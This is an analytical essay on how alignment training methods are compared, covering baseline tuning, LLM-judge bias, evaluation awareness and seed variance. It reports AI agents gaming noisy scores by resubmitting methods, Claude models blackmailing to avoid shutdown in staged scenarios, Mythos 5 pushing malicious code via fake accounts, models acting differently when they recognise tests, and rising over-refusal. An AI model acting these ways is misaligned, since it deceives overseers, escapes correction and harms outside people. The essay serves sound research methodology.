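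Li reports using each method's "published default hyperparameters" for the 20-way comparison, but lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5, and PyTorch's documentation for its own version of SimPO gives the same typical range, with a default of 2.0. Li's $\beta$ is at least 20 times smaller than recommended.

The effect on training follows from SimPO's loss. Write $g$ for the gap between the average log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers. The force with which training pushes the two answers apart is proportional to

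$$\sigma(\gamma - \beta g)$$

which drops below one half once $g$ exceeds $\gamma/\beta$. In the settings that Meng and colleagues chose for their four models, $\gamma/\beta$ was between 0.12 and 0.8. In Li's it was 5. At that gap, a typical token in the preferred answer would be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer, which hardly any pair will reach.

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, which Meng and colleagues used for one model, the force is 0.40 when the gap is 0.7 and 0.007 when the gap is 3, so training barely pushes on pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. With Li's settings, the force is 0.61 and 0.55 at the same gaps, so training pushes on every pair almost equally.

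Li's results at 1.5B are therefore poor evidence against SimPO used as its developers recommend. But the settings can't fully explain those results, because SimPO came first at 7B with the same settings. Li's settings for DPO may not have been the best either. Mahadik et al. and Zhao et al. both settled on a $\beta$ of 0.01 for DPO, a tenth of Li's value, although on other models and tasks.

Li gives three reasons for not tuning each variant: default settings reflect what practitioners do, tuning 20 methods would take a great many runs, and tuning is unlikely to change the conclusion. The first reason is fair, and the study is useful to someone who plans to run a method once with standard settings. The third is hard to accept because Mahadik and colleagues found that the choice of settings could make a bigger difference than DPO's whole gain over SFT.

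The cost would also have been manageable. Li's 100 runs at 1.5B took about 30 GPU-hours of training, and testing each model took roughly a quarter of an hour. Trying 20 settings for each of the 20 methods would have needed about 220 GPU-hours, or some $670 at Li's price of $3 an hour. The entire study used about the same amount of GPU time.

Li's study also shows that a baseline can be unfair even when a neutral party runs the comparison. Unlike a developer, who knows one method well and neglects the rest, an outsider may not know any of the methods well enough to notice a wrong setting.

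### When only one side can iterate

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) is a useful example because it openly discloses the imbalance in tuning. In this Anthropic study, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, checked the score and tried again.

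For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The team implemented their methods faithfully and trained with three different seeds, but the researchers could not revise their methods after seeing the results.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. By the formula above, the best of 150 equally good attempts should be 2.65 standard deviations above the average, compared with 1.27 for the best of six.

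The scoring rule made a single attempt even riskier. Each method's score was a geometric mean over several benchmarks, which drops to zero if the method fails to improve even one of them. Someone who can iterate will notice the failure and fix it. On three of the seven problems, no human idea scored above zero without harming the model's general abilities.

Anthropic's summary of the study highlights the result on deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the human researchers closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the humans' figure averages the ideas of six people, good and bad. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead.

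Anthropic and Chen et al. both caution that this is not a direct comparison, because the humans could not iterate. They see it as support for a division of labour in which AI finds promising methods and people refine them. The gains over the untrained models are better supported, because on all ten problems the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Chen and colleagues came closer to equal treatment in one experiment. They started 30 agent runs from human ideas, which the agents could improve, and these did no better than 30 runs where the agents chose their own direction. If the agents' own ideas had been far better, the runs that started from human ideas should have done worse. Iteration probably mattered more than where the idea came from, though the agents were free to drop the human idea if something else worked better.

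Some agents exploited noise in the scores by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. The team found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs it monitored, and this was one of the main kinds. Human developers can also rerun their own method until it looks good, and readers would rarely be able to tell from the paper.

### Fair ways to tune a baseline

A developer who wants a fair comparison has three main options.

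| Approach | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give every method the same tuning budget | Many more training runs | The search covers the wrong range for one method |
| Use the settings that the rival's authors published | One or two runs | Those settings suit a different model or dataset |
| Let the rival's authors tune their own method | Time, coordination and access to the model | They decline, or tune too closely to the test |

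The simplest rule, which Podstawski recommends, is to give each method an equal tuning budget. The budget can be counted in settings or in computing time, and the choice matters. With an equal number of settings, a method with two hyperparameters gets a coarser search than a method with one. With equal computing time, slow methods get fewer tries. In Li's study, one run at 1.5B used about 2.8 GPU-hours for online reinforcement learning and a third of a GPU-hour for DPO, so equal computing time would allow about eight DPO runs for every run of online reinforcement learning. Reporting the score of every setting would let readers compare the methods under either kind of budget.

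Each method also needs its own search range, ideally around the values its authors recommend. If the best setting is at the edge of the range, the developer should extend the search, as Mahadik and colleagues advise.

Short runs can reduce the computing time needed for tuning. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings about 30% of the way through training predicted the final ranking fairly well, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.90 on the Qwen3 models. A developer could train 20 settings for 30% of the usual time and finish only the best five. That would take the computing time of 9.5 full runs instead of 20, though it might drop the setting that would have finished best.

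Using the rival method's published settings takes much less compute than searching for new ones, and it guards against careless mistakes such as a $\beta$ that is 20 times too small. It works best when the developer also uses the rival paper's model and data, because the settings then fit and the published score provides a check. If the developer's run of the rival method scores well below that, something is probably wrong with the run. On a different model or dataset, the published settings are only a starting point for a new search.

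The strongest safeguard against poor tuning is to let the rival method's creators tune it, because they know it best and want it to win. For a fair comparison, both sides need the same tuning budget and a final test that neither has seen. However, the creators may have moved on to other work, and a company may not want outsiders to train its private models. An easier option is to send the creators the planned settings before the experiment and ask whether they would change anything.

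Developers who work with small open models can afford to tune both methods equally, so they have little excuse for trying only one setting for the baseline. On the largest models, even a second full run may cost too much, and tuning on a smaller model is risky because good settings may not carry over. Developers in that position can still report how many settings they tried for each method, including those from early exploration. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a lead of a few points came from the method or from more tuning.

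## Whether the choice of measure decides the winner

A developer who tunes both methods equally still has to decide how to score them. Alignment has no agreed outcome to measure, unlike a heart drug trial, where most doctors would agree that heart attacks and deaths are what matter. For a model, behaving as its makers intend can mean being honest, refusing to help with crimes, accepting correction or not cheating at its tasks. The worst failures are also too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Developers therefore rely on substitutes, such as an LLM judge's preferences or a model's behaviour in invented situations. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI.

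These substitutes often disagree. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI scored 13 of the company's models on 33 alignment tests and checked whether the tests ranked the models in the same order (*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). The average correlation between two tests was 0.107, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. That is only slightly more than chance would produce. Even two tests of reward hacking (exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task) did not agree closely.

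With many loosely related tests available, a developer can usually find one that favours a given method. Suppose a method is no better than its baseline, and each test has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck. The chance that at least one of $k$ independent tests does so is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 40% for ten tests and 93% for 53. A developer doesn't need to be cynical to benefit from this. Someone who designed a method to reduce deception will naturally test it for deception, and may never run the tests on which it does worse. In Li's study, methods that were 19 points apart on one maths test were half a point apart on another.

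### Win rates from an LLM judge

The cheapest measure to run is a win rate, the share of questions on which an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to another. Meng and colleagues used win rates to compare SimPO with DPO. LLM judges have several biases, some easier to correct than others.

One problem with using models as judges is that their verdicts can depend on the order of the answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge one another's answers to 194 prompts. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 55.4% of cases. These models date from 2024, and newer judges may be more consistent. In any case, a developer can run every comparison in both orders and average the results.

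Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so a training method can raise a model's win rate just by making it wordier. AlpacaEval 2 therefore offers a length-controlled win rate. It fits a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified form is

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(a + c\,d)$$

Here $d$ is how much longer the model's answer is than its rival's, $c$ is how strongly the judge rewards length, and $a$ is the advantage that length does not explain. Setting $d$ to zero estimates the win rate if both answers were equally long. With the invented values $a = -0.2$ and $c\,d = 0.6$, the raw win rate is 60% and the corrected one is 45%, so an apparent win becomes a loss.

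The length correction is less reliable when one method's answers are nearly always longer, because there are few pairs of similar length to estimate from and the corrected figure is mostly extrapolation. The formula also doesn't distinguish padding from useful content, or correct for other surface features. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) found that judges reward formatting, fluency and a confident tone. In one example, judges gave more than nine out of ten to a business plan for a private tutoring company in China, and none of them identified the government's ban on such businesses.

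Favouritism is harder to measure, because a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be right that they are better. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three. Yi's answers were weaker, but they also did better with the Yi judge, at 49.7% against 42.1%. All four families showed some favouritism, averaging 6.7 points. The answers each judge scored from its own family came from a model of a different size, so no judge scored its own answers.

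Familiarity seems to be part of the reason. On average, judges assigned each token of their own family's text about twice the probability they assigned to a token from another family. When Awuni and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%, although they caution that this does not prove familiarity is the cause.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of answers to medical questions, found that hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of judges' preference for their own answers. The Qwen model's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but as a judge it ranked them higher than the other judges did.

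*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *UDA* (2025), the self-preference bias on one set of questions ranged from −38% to +90%, so some judges underrated their own answers. Readers therefore can't correct for self-preference by the same amount for every judge. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares each judge's scores with trusted reference judgments.

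A judge's bias towards its own model family matters less when comparing training methods than when comparing finished models. Two methods applied to the same starting model produce two members of the same family, so most of the bias cancels out. It may not cancel if one method trains on text or preferences from the judge's family, since that could pull the model towards the judge's style. An advantage of 6.7 points would then be serious, because it is larger than SimPO's biggest lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 (6.4 points) and larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent entries in a top ten for that test.

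When Song and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models on 100 writing tasks, the three judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. This is only somewhat reassuring, because the models ranged from raw pretrained ones averaging 1.2 out of ten to a strong reasoning model averaging 7.8, and any competent judge could put them in order. On individual answers the correlation was only 0.72, and the judges agreed less about the better models. Two versions of one model that differ only in their training loss are much harder to tell apart.

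These studies compare models, and none measures how often a different judge would reverse the order of two training methods. A developer could check this at little cost by saving the answers from the models trained with each method and having judges from three companies score them.

### Training on something close to the test

Many alignment tests put a model in an invented situation and count how often it misbehaves. Each trial gives a clear yes or no, but small details of the situation can change the result. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged fictional cancer research much less often when the AI in the story was called Claude than when it had another name. A developer can therefore change the score by choosing the name.

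Their study, *Teaching Claude Why*, also describes a method that wins on one measure and fails on another. In earlier tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured its average rate of misconduct in three staged scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

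| Added training data | Tokens (millions) | Misconduct in staged scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with the AI behaving well | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better-reasoned answers | 29 | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The developers got the better-reasoned answers by giving Claude extra instructions, telling it, for example, to be open about its uncertainty and defer to human decisions. They removed these instructions before training. The answers explained why the AI would not misbehave. The advice data was less like the test because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it.

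According to the table, 85 million tokens of test-like data and three million tokens of advice worked equally well. But Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit, in which AI models test the trained model in a wide range of situations and score its behaviour. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. The post shows the audit scores only in a chart.

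Anthropic had already seen something similar with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it trained on staged scenarios. The model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on. The two models also differ in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes the rest harder to detect.

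The study is less clear about why the advice worked. Its developers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit the company's constitution. Without that step, misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no added data. The description of the test-like data mentions no such rewriting, so the advice may have done better in the audit partly because its answers were better, not only because the situations were different.

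Kutasov and colleagues also used the test behind the misconduct rates to guide their work. They tried many versions of their training data and describe this iteration as one of the most important parts of the project. A test used to help choose a version is no longer fully held out, even if the training data looks nothing like it. The audit is better evidence, though Anthropic built that too.

Anthropic reported that its obvious fix had failed the audit, and outsiders could not have discovered this because they cannot retrain Claude. This supports the view that readers should judge a comparison by its design, since a test unlike the training data exposed the problem even though the developer ran it. But the failed approach was the baseline for the one Kutasov and colleagues recommend, so reporting its failure helped their case. The more damaging admission was that Anthropic had used the failed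 approach on two released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19% in another experiment. Results on a simpler version of the audit improved too, and the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning. These results make it less likely that the success of the advice data was a quirk of one dataset.

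### Counting wins over 53 tests

In work published in June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues took a different approach and reported a very large number of tests. They trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing for reinforcement learning. The baseline used only ordinary training data. For the other model, they replaced 5% of that data with realistic conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering, and rewarded 15 "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction.

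The new method and the baseline used equal compute, so the new method could not win just by training for longer. But the baseline was ordinary training, so the study does not show whether rewarding these traits works better than another alignment method, such as deliberative alignment.

On new conversations that tested seven of the trained traits, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.61. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 other tests, some public and some internal to OpenAI. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points.

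A sign test shows how surprising 44 wins would be if the two models were equally good. Each test would then be like a coin toss, with 26.5 wins expected and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{53}/2$, or 3.64:

$$z = \frac{44 - 26.5}{3.64} \approx 4.8$$

If the 53 tests were independent, a result 4.8 standard deviations above expectation would occur by chance less than once in a million attempts. The real probability is higher, because a model that happens to be a little more cautious than its twin will do better on many of the tests at once.

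The correlation between tests gives a rough idea of how many independent ones the 53 are worth. If $n$ tests have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is about as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent tests. With $\rho = 0.107$, the 53 tests are worth about eight. The correlation between wins and losses should be somewhat weaker than between scores, and allowing for that gives about 12. Ten is a reasonable middle figure.

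Winning 44 of 53 is roughly equivalent to winning eight of ten. The chance of at least eight heads in ten coin tosses is

$$\frac{45 + 10 + 1}{1024} \approx 0.055$$

which just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. The exact figure means little, partly because 44 of 53 is really 8.3 in ten, and a calculation without rounding gives about 0.02. The correlation also comes from 13 released models and could differ for two models trained from the same start. Still, the win count is much weaker evidence than odds of one in a million suggest.

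### What the count leaves out

A count treats a gain of a tenth of a point and a gain of 20 points as equal. Sixteen of OpenAI's 53 tests drew on data from real use of its products, processed to protect privacy. Jagadeesh and colleagues report those results separately, so readers can work out the results for the other 37 by subtraction.

| Tests | Wins | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 based on real use | 14 (88%) | 3.6 |
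| The other 37 | 30 (81%) | 11.5 |
| All 53 | 44 (83%) | 9.1 |

The method wins on a higher share of the tests based on real use, but its average gain on them is less than a third as large. For someone deciding whether to use the method, 3.6 points is probably a better guide than 9.1. The smaller gain could have an innocent explanation, such as a baseline that already did well on those tests and had less room to improve.

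In the full paper, Jagadeesh and colleagues correct for the number of tests and report a significant improvement on 30 of the 53, a significant decline on three, and no clear difference on the other 20. The margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs. OpenAI's blog post about the study reports the 44 wins but not how many results were significant.

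Two further experiments support the method better than the count does. In one, the developers rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, and the model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points. In the other, they used the same conversations as the main experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This model was not significantly better than the baseline on any of ten tests, while the trait-trained model was better on seven. The reward therefore seems to matter more than the conversations. A single lucky run is also a less likely explanation, since these were separate training runs.

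Some of the gain may come from general ability. The trait-trained model also did 7.1 points better on a software engineering test and 4.7 points better on graduate-level science questions, although it was not trained to improve on either. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that alignment tests partly measure capability. When they removed the capability component from the 33 tests, the average correlation fell from 0.107 to 0.063.

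A drawback of the method was that the model refused to answer more questions. The share it refused rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, and from 7% to 40% on a test of unhealthy emotional reliance. Refusing is sometimes the right response to a test question, but a model can also improve its safety score by refusing too much.

To check whether refusals explained the gains, the developers compared the models on 20 tests, keeping only the questions that both had answered. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of the tests, by an average of 11.0 points. But seven of the 20 tests measured traits that it had been trained to show. On the other 13, it gained an average of 6.1 points. It gained only 0.2 points on a test of scheming and lost 0.3 on a test of deception in the model's reasoning, so refusals may explain much of any improvement on those two tests.

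The developers also tested whether the good behaviour would last. A prompt telling the models to give bad medical advice lowered the trait-trained model's average score by 0.12 and the baseline's by 0.25. In another experiment, the developers trained models to give bad medical advice. On a general test of misalignment, the trait-trained model's score then fell by 0.08 and its comparison model's by 0.36. This time the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, and Jagadeesh and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced the same resistance.

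### When a model recognises the test

Scores from staged scenarios are useful only if a model behaves the same way outside them. If a training method makes a model better at recognising when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, misconduct can fall in tests while staying the same in ordinary use.

Let $q$ be the share of test cases that a model recognises, $m_1$ its rate of misconduct in those cases and $m_0$ its rate in the rest. The test then measures

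$$m = q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0$$

Suppose two hypothetical models each misbehave 2% of the time when they recognise a test and 20% of the time when they don't. The baseline model recognises 30% of the test cases as tests, so its measured misconduct rate is 14.6%. The model trained with the new method recognises 80%, so its rate is 5.6%. The new method seems to have removed more than half of the misconduct, but both models would misbehave 20% of the time in ordinary use if neither mistakes it for a test.

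Training on scenarios that resemble the test could easily have this effect. That effect would fit Kutasov and colleagues' finding that misconduct fell in the staged scenarios but not in the audit. The finding also fits a simpler explanation, that the model learned how to behave in one kind of story.

Overseeing advanced models is becoming harder in general. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening.

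Anthropic has measured evaluation awareness in its own models, using tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. It found such cases in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Automated audits cover more situations than a few staged scenarios, but evaluation awareness affects them too.

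A recent incident shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model behaves better because of its training or because it recognises a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, the model Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). Newer models behaved better in later investigations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether they did so because of improved training or because they were aware of the test.

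A model's awareness that it is being tested casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test, and developers' claims of improvement depend on good behaviour.

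Testing on real conversations is one way to reduce the problem, because the prompts contain fewer signs of a test. Jagadeesh and colleagues used 16 tests based on real use for this purpose. The improvement on those tests is evidence that the method did more than teach the model to recognise artificial prompts. The gain was much smaller than on the other tests, as expected if recognition explained part of the improvement there, but this doesn't prove that it did.

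### What a convincing measure needs

A developer should name the main measure before seeing any results. Running 53 tests is fine if the developer lists them all in advance and reports every one, because readers can then correct for the number of tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues don't explain how they chose their 53, so readers can't tell whether other available tests would have changed the count.

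People without a stake in the method should build the measure. Their measure may be less realistic, though, because the company holds the real conversations and outsiders cannot check tests based on them. A developer can use both public tests built by outsiders and private tests based on real conversations, and report the results separately so that readers can see if the gain is much larger on one than on the other.

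The measure should be unlike the training data, and the developer should not have used it to choose between versions of the method. A test on a different topic or in a different format may still be too similar to the training data. Jagadeesh and colleagues concede that their tests of deception and cheating may depend on the same tendency towards honesty that they trained. If so, the method may have taught honesty in general, as they hoped, but its success on those tests is weak evidence about unrelated failures.

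A method's drawbacks belong in the same table as its gains. The full OpenAI paper reports that refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, but the blog post omits this. At a million such conversations a day, that would mean about 12,000 more refusals. A company might reasonably accept that increase for a safer model, but a reader who sees only the 44 wins doesn't know about the trade-off.

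## Whether the difference is larger than chance variation

Even if a developer tunes the baseline well and chooses a sensible measure, a four-point lead may be due to chance if two runs of the same method with different seeds can easily differ by that much.

### Where the variation comes from

A score can vary for at least five reasons, and repeating an experiment reveals only the variation that comes from whatever the developer changes.

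| Source of variation | How to observe it | Does the usual error bar include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which test questions the developer used | Compare scores from question to question | Yes |
| Which answers the model happened to give | Put the same questions to the same model again | Yes |
| The judge | Have the same answers scored again, ideally by another judge | Only the judge's random errors |
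| The training seed | Train again with a new seed | No |
| Which training data the developer drew | Train again on newly drawn data | No |

Suppose a developer trains a model $R$ times with one method and tests every resulting model on the same $N$ questions. The variance of the method's mean score is then roughly

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{N}$$

Here $\sigma_T$ is the standard deviation between training runs, and $\sigma_Q$ is the standard deviation between questions, including random variation in individual answers. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which measures how far the mean score is likely to be from the method's true average.

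For example, let $\sigma_T$ be 2 points. If a model gets about half the questions right, $\sigma_Q$ is about 50 points, because each question scores either 0 or 100.

| Training runs | Test questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 805 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8,050 | 2.1 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 2.0 |
| 10 | 805 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 8,050 | 0.8 |

With a single training run, adding questions cannot bring the standard error below 2 points, because they all test the same trained model. More questions give a better estimate of how good that model is, but not of how good another model trained the same way would be.

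Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, gives a fuller version of the formula, with extra terms for repeated answers and for questions that suit one run better than another. Reveron-Fonseca trained small agents to find objects in a grid world, and about ten runs per method were enough to detect a 10-point gap in success rates. Detecting the same gap would have taken about a hundred runs per method when each run was reduced to a verdict on whether the agent had learned the task, because 76% of the variation in those verdicts was noise from the test itself.

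Some of the spread between runs may come from luck on the particular test questions, so it should not all be treated as training variance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times, changing only the seed, and split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other. The runs were almost equally good but had been lucky on different images, so in this case a larger test set would have removed most of the spread. A developer should therefore subtract the variance due to the limited test set before estimating $\sigma_T$.

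Jordan found two exceptions. Runs really differed in quality when fine-tuning a language model was unstable, and when the test differed from the training data. Comparisons of alignment methods often involve fine-tuning a language model, and a good alignment test should differ from the training data, so Jordan's reassuring result may not apply to these comparisons.

### What the usual error bar leaves out

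*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard way to calculate an error bar for a language model's score. The standard error is the standard deviation of the question scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the model's score. This is the right calculation for choosing between two finished models, but it accounts only for variation from the choice of questions, so it can't show whether a training method would produce a better model if someone used it again.

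Even this partial error bar is often too small. Some tests include several questions about the same passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small.

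Readers also need to check what a paper means by "seed". Some papers report results over several evaluation seeds, which change only the answers that one trained model gives. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports results for both evaluation seeds and separate training runs. Three training runs of its method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on a test of 500 maths problems, while repeated tests of a single trained model typically varied by about 0.6 points. An error bar of ±0.6 points, though accurate for that one model, would greatly understate how much the method's results vary between training runs.

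On a small test, evaluation seeds alone can change the result a great deal. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 evaluation seeds each. On two competition maths tests with 30 and 40 questions, where a single question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points, they report swings of 5 to 15 points. (They call these standard deviations, but random answers to 30 questions can't produce one above about nine points, so the larger figures are probably ranges.)

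Several teams had reported gains from applying reinforcement learning to a small DeepSeek model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that, on a 30-question test, all these gains fell within the range of scores that the original model produced by chance. They recommend averaging scores over at least ten evaluations. They did not retrain any of the models, so this range leaves out variation between training runs, and the full uncertainty about the methods is larger.

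Better analysis can make smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers a coding test with 164 questions. If each model answers once and the analyst compares only the two averages, the gap must be at least about 11 points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models question by question lowers the threshold to 8 points, because some questions are hard for both. Also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. These methods make the comparison much more precise with little extra work, but they don't reduce the variance that comes from training.

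### How far apart identical training runs can be

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos described fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. They spent weeks comparing training data and recipes, then trained one configuration three times with different seeds. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of about 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any data or recipe change they had tested.

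The usual error bar for a test of that size was ±3.4 points, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated that the variation from training was roughly twice as large. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40, but they didn't have the resources for either.

These estimates are very uncertain. Three runs gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. By the same formula, confirming the largest effect could take anywhere from three to about 400 runs. The scores also suggest that training usually goes well but occasionally goes badly, and three runs are too few to estimate how often it goes badly.

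Across 15 separately trained models, one kind of recipe scored 6.9 points higher than another. Chance alone would produce a difference this large less than one time in a thousand. The difference is smaller than the range across the three seeds, but averaging over many runs made it detectable.

Two other measures were much more stable. All three models reasoned in Greek essentially all the time, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged only from 132 to 152 words. But the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%. So a behavioural measure can be steadier than a test of accuracy, but a developer has to check how much each one varies.

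Variation between training runs is sometimes too small to explain the difference between two methods. *MLToolBench* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning methods on a 35-billion-parameter model, training it three times with each. On tasks like those used in training, one method averaged 68.7% and the other 47.9%, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0 points. Even on unfamiliar tasks, where the gap was only five points, every run of the better method beat every run of the other. All the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, which may have reduced the variation between them.

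The choice of training data can matter more than the seed. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained an agent on three separately collected batches of data, using eight seeds for each. The seed alone accounted for at most 10% of the variation. Most of it came from the batch and from differences between runs that neither the batch nor the seed explained. A developer who changes the seed but reuses the data will miss any variation that comes from the data.

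### Variation in safety behaviour

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety varies between training runs. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, on ordinary instructions and answers, which is known to weaken a model's refusals. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests.

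In the most extreme case, a Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests depending on the seed. A developer comparing a new safety method with a baseline could therefore report a nine-point improvement that was due only to the seed.

Fine-tuning substantially increased compliance in every case, though, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect correctly. Single runs were less reliable for smaller effects. On average, the Llama models complied more often at a higher temperature, but Fraser and colleagues note that a researcher with only one fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise.

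The pretrained model is another source of variation. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training. By their estimate, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, the particular pretraining run for 32%, and the seed of the safety training for 19%. Developers usually compare alignment methods on one or a few pretrained models. Repeating only the alignment training shows how reliable the result is for those models, but not whether it would hold for another model pretrained in the same way.

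### How many runs are enough

A power calculation shows how many runs an experiment needs to detect a gap of a given size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\Delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

$$R = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma_T}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. This assumes that the test is large enough for question noise not to matter. With a standard deviation of 2 points, a 4-point gap requires $2 \times (2.8 \times 2/4)^2 = 3.9$ runs, or four in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, makes the same calculation with the 5-point standard deviation measured in its own experiments.

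| True gap (points) | Runs per method, standard deviation of 2 points | Runs per method, standard deviation of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | 25 |
| 3 | 7 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 99 |
| 1 | 63 | 393 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many runs. The smallest figures are slightly too low, because a developer with four runs per method must also estimate the standard deviation from those runs. An ordinary t-test would require five or six runs per method.

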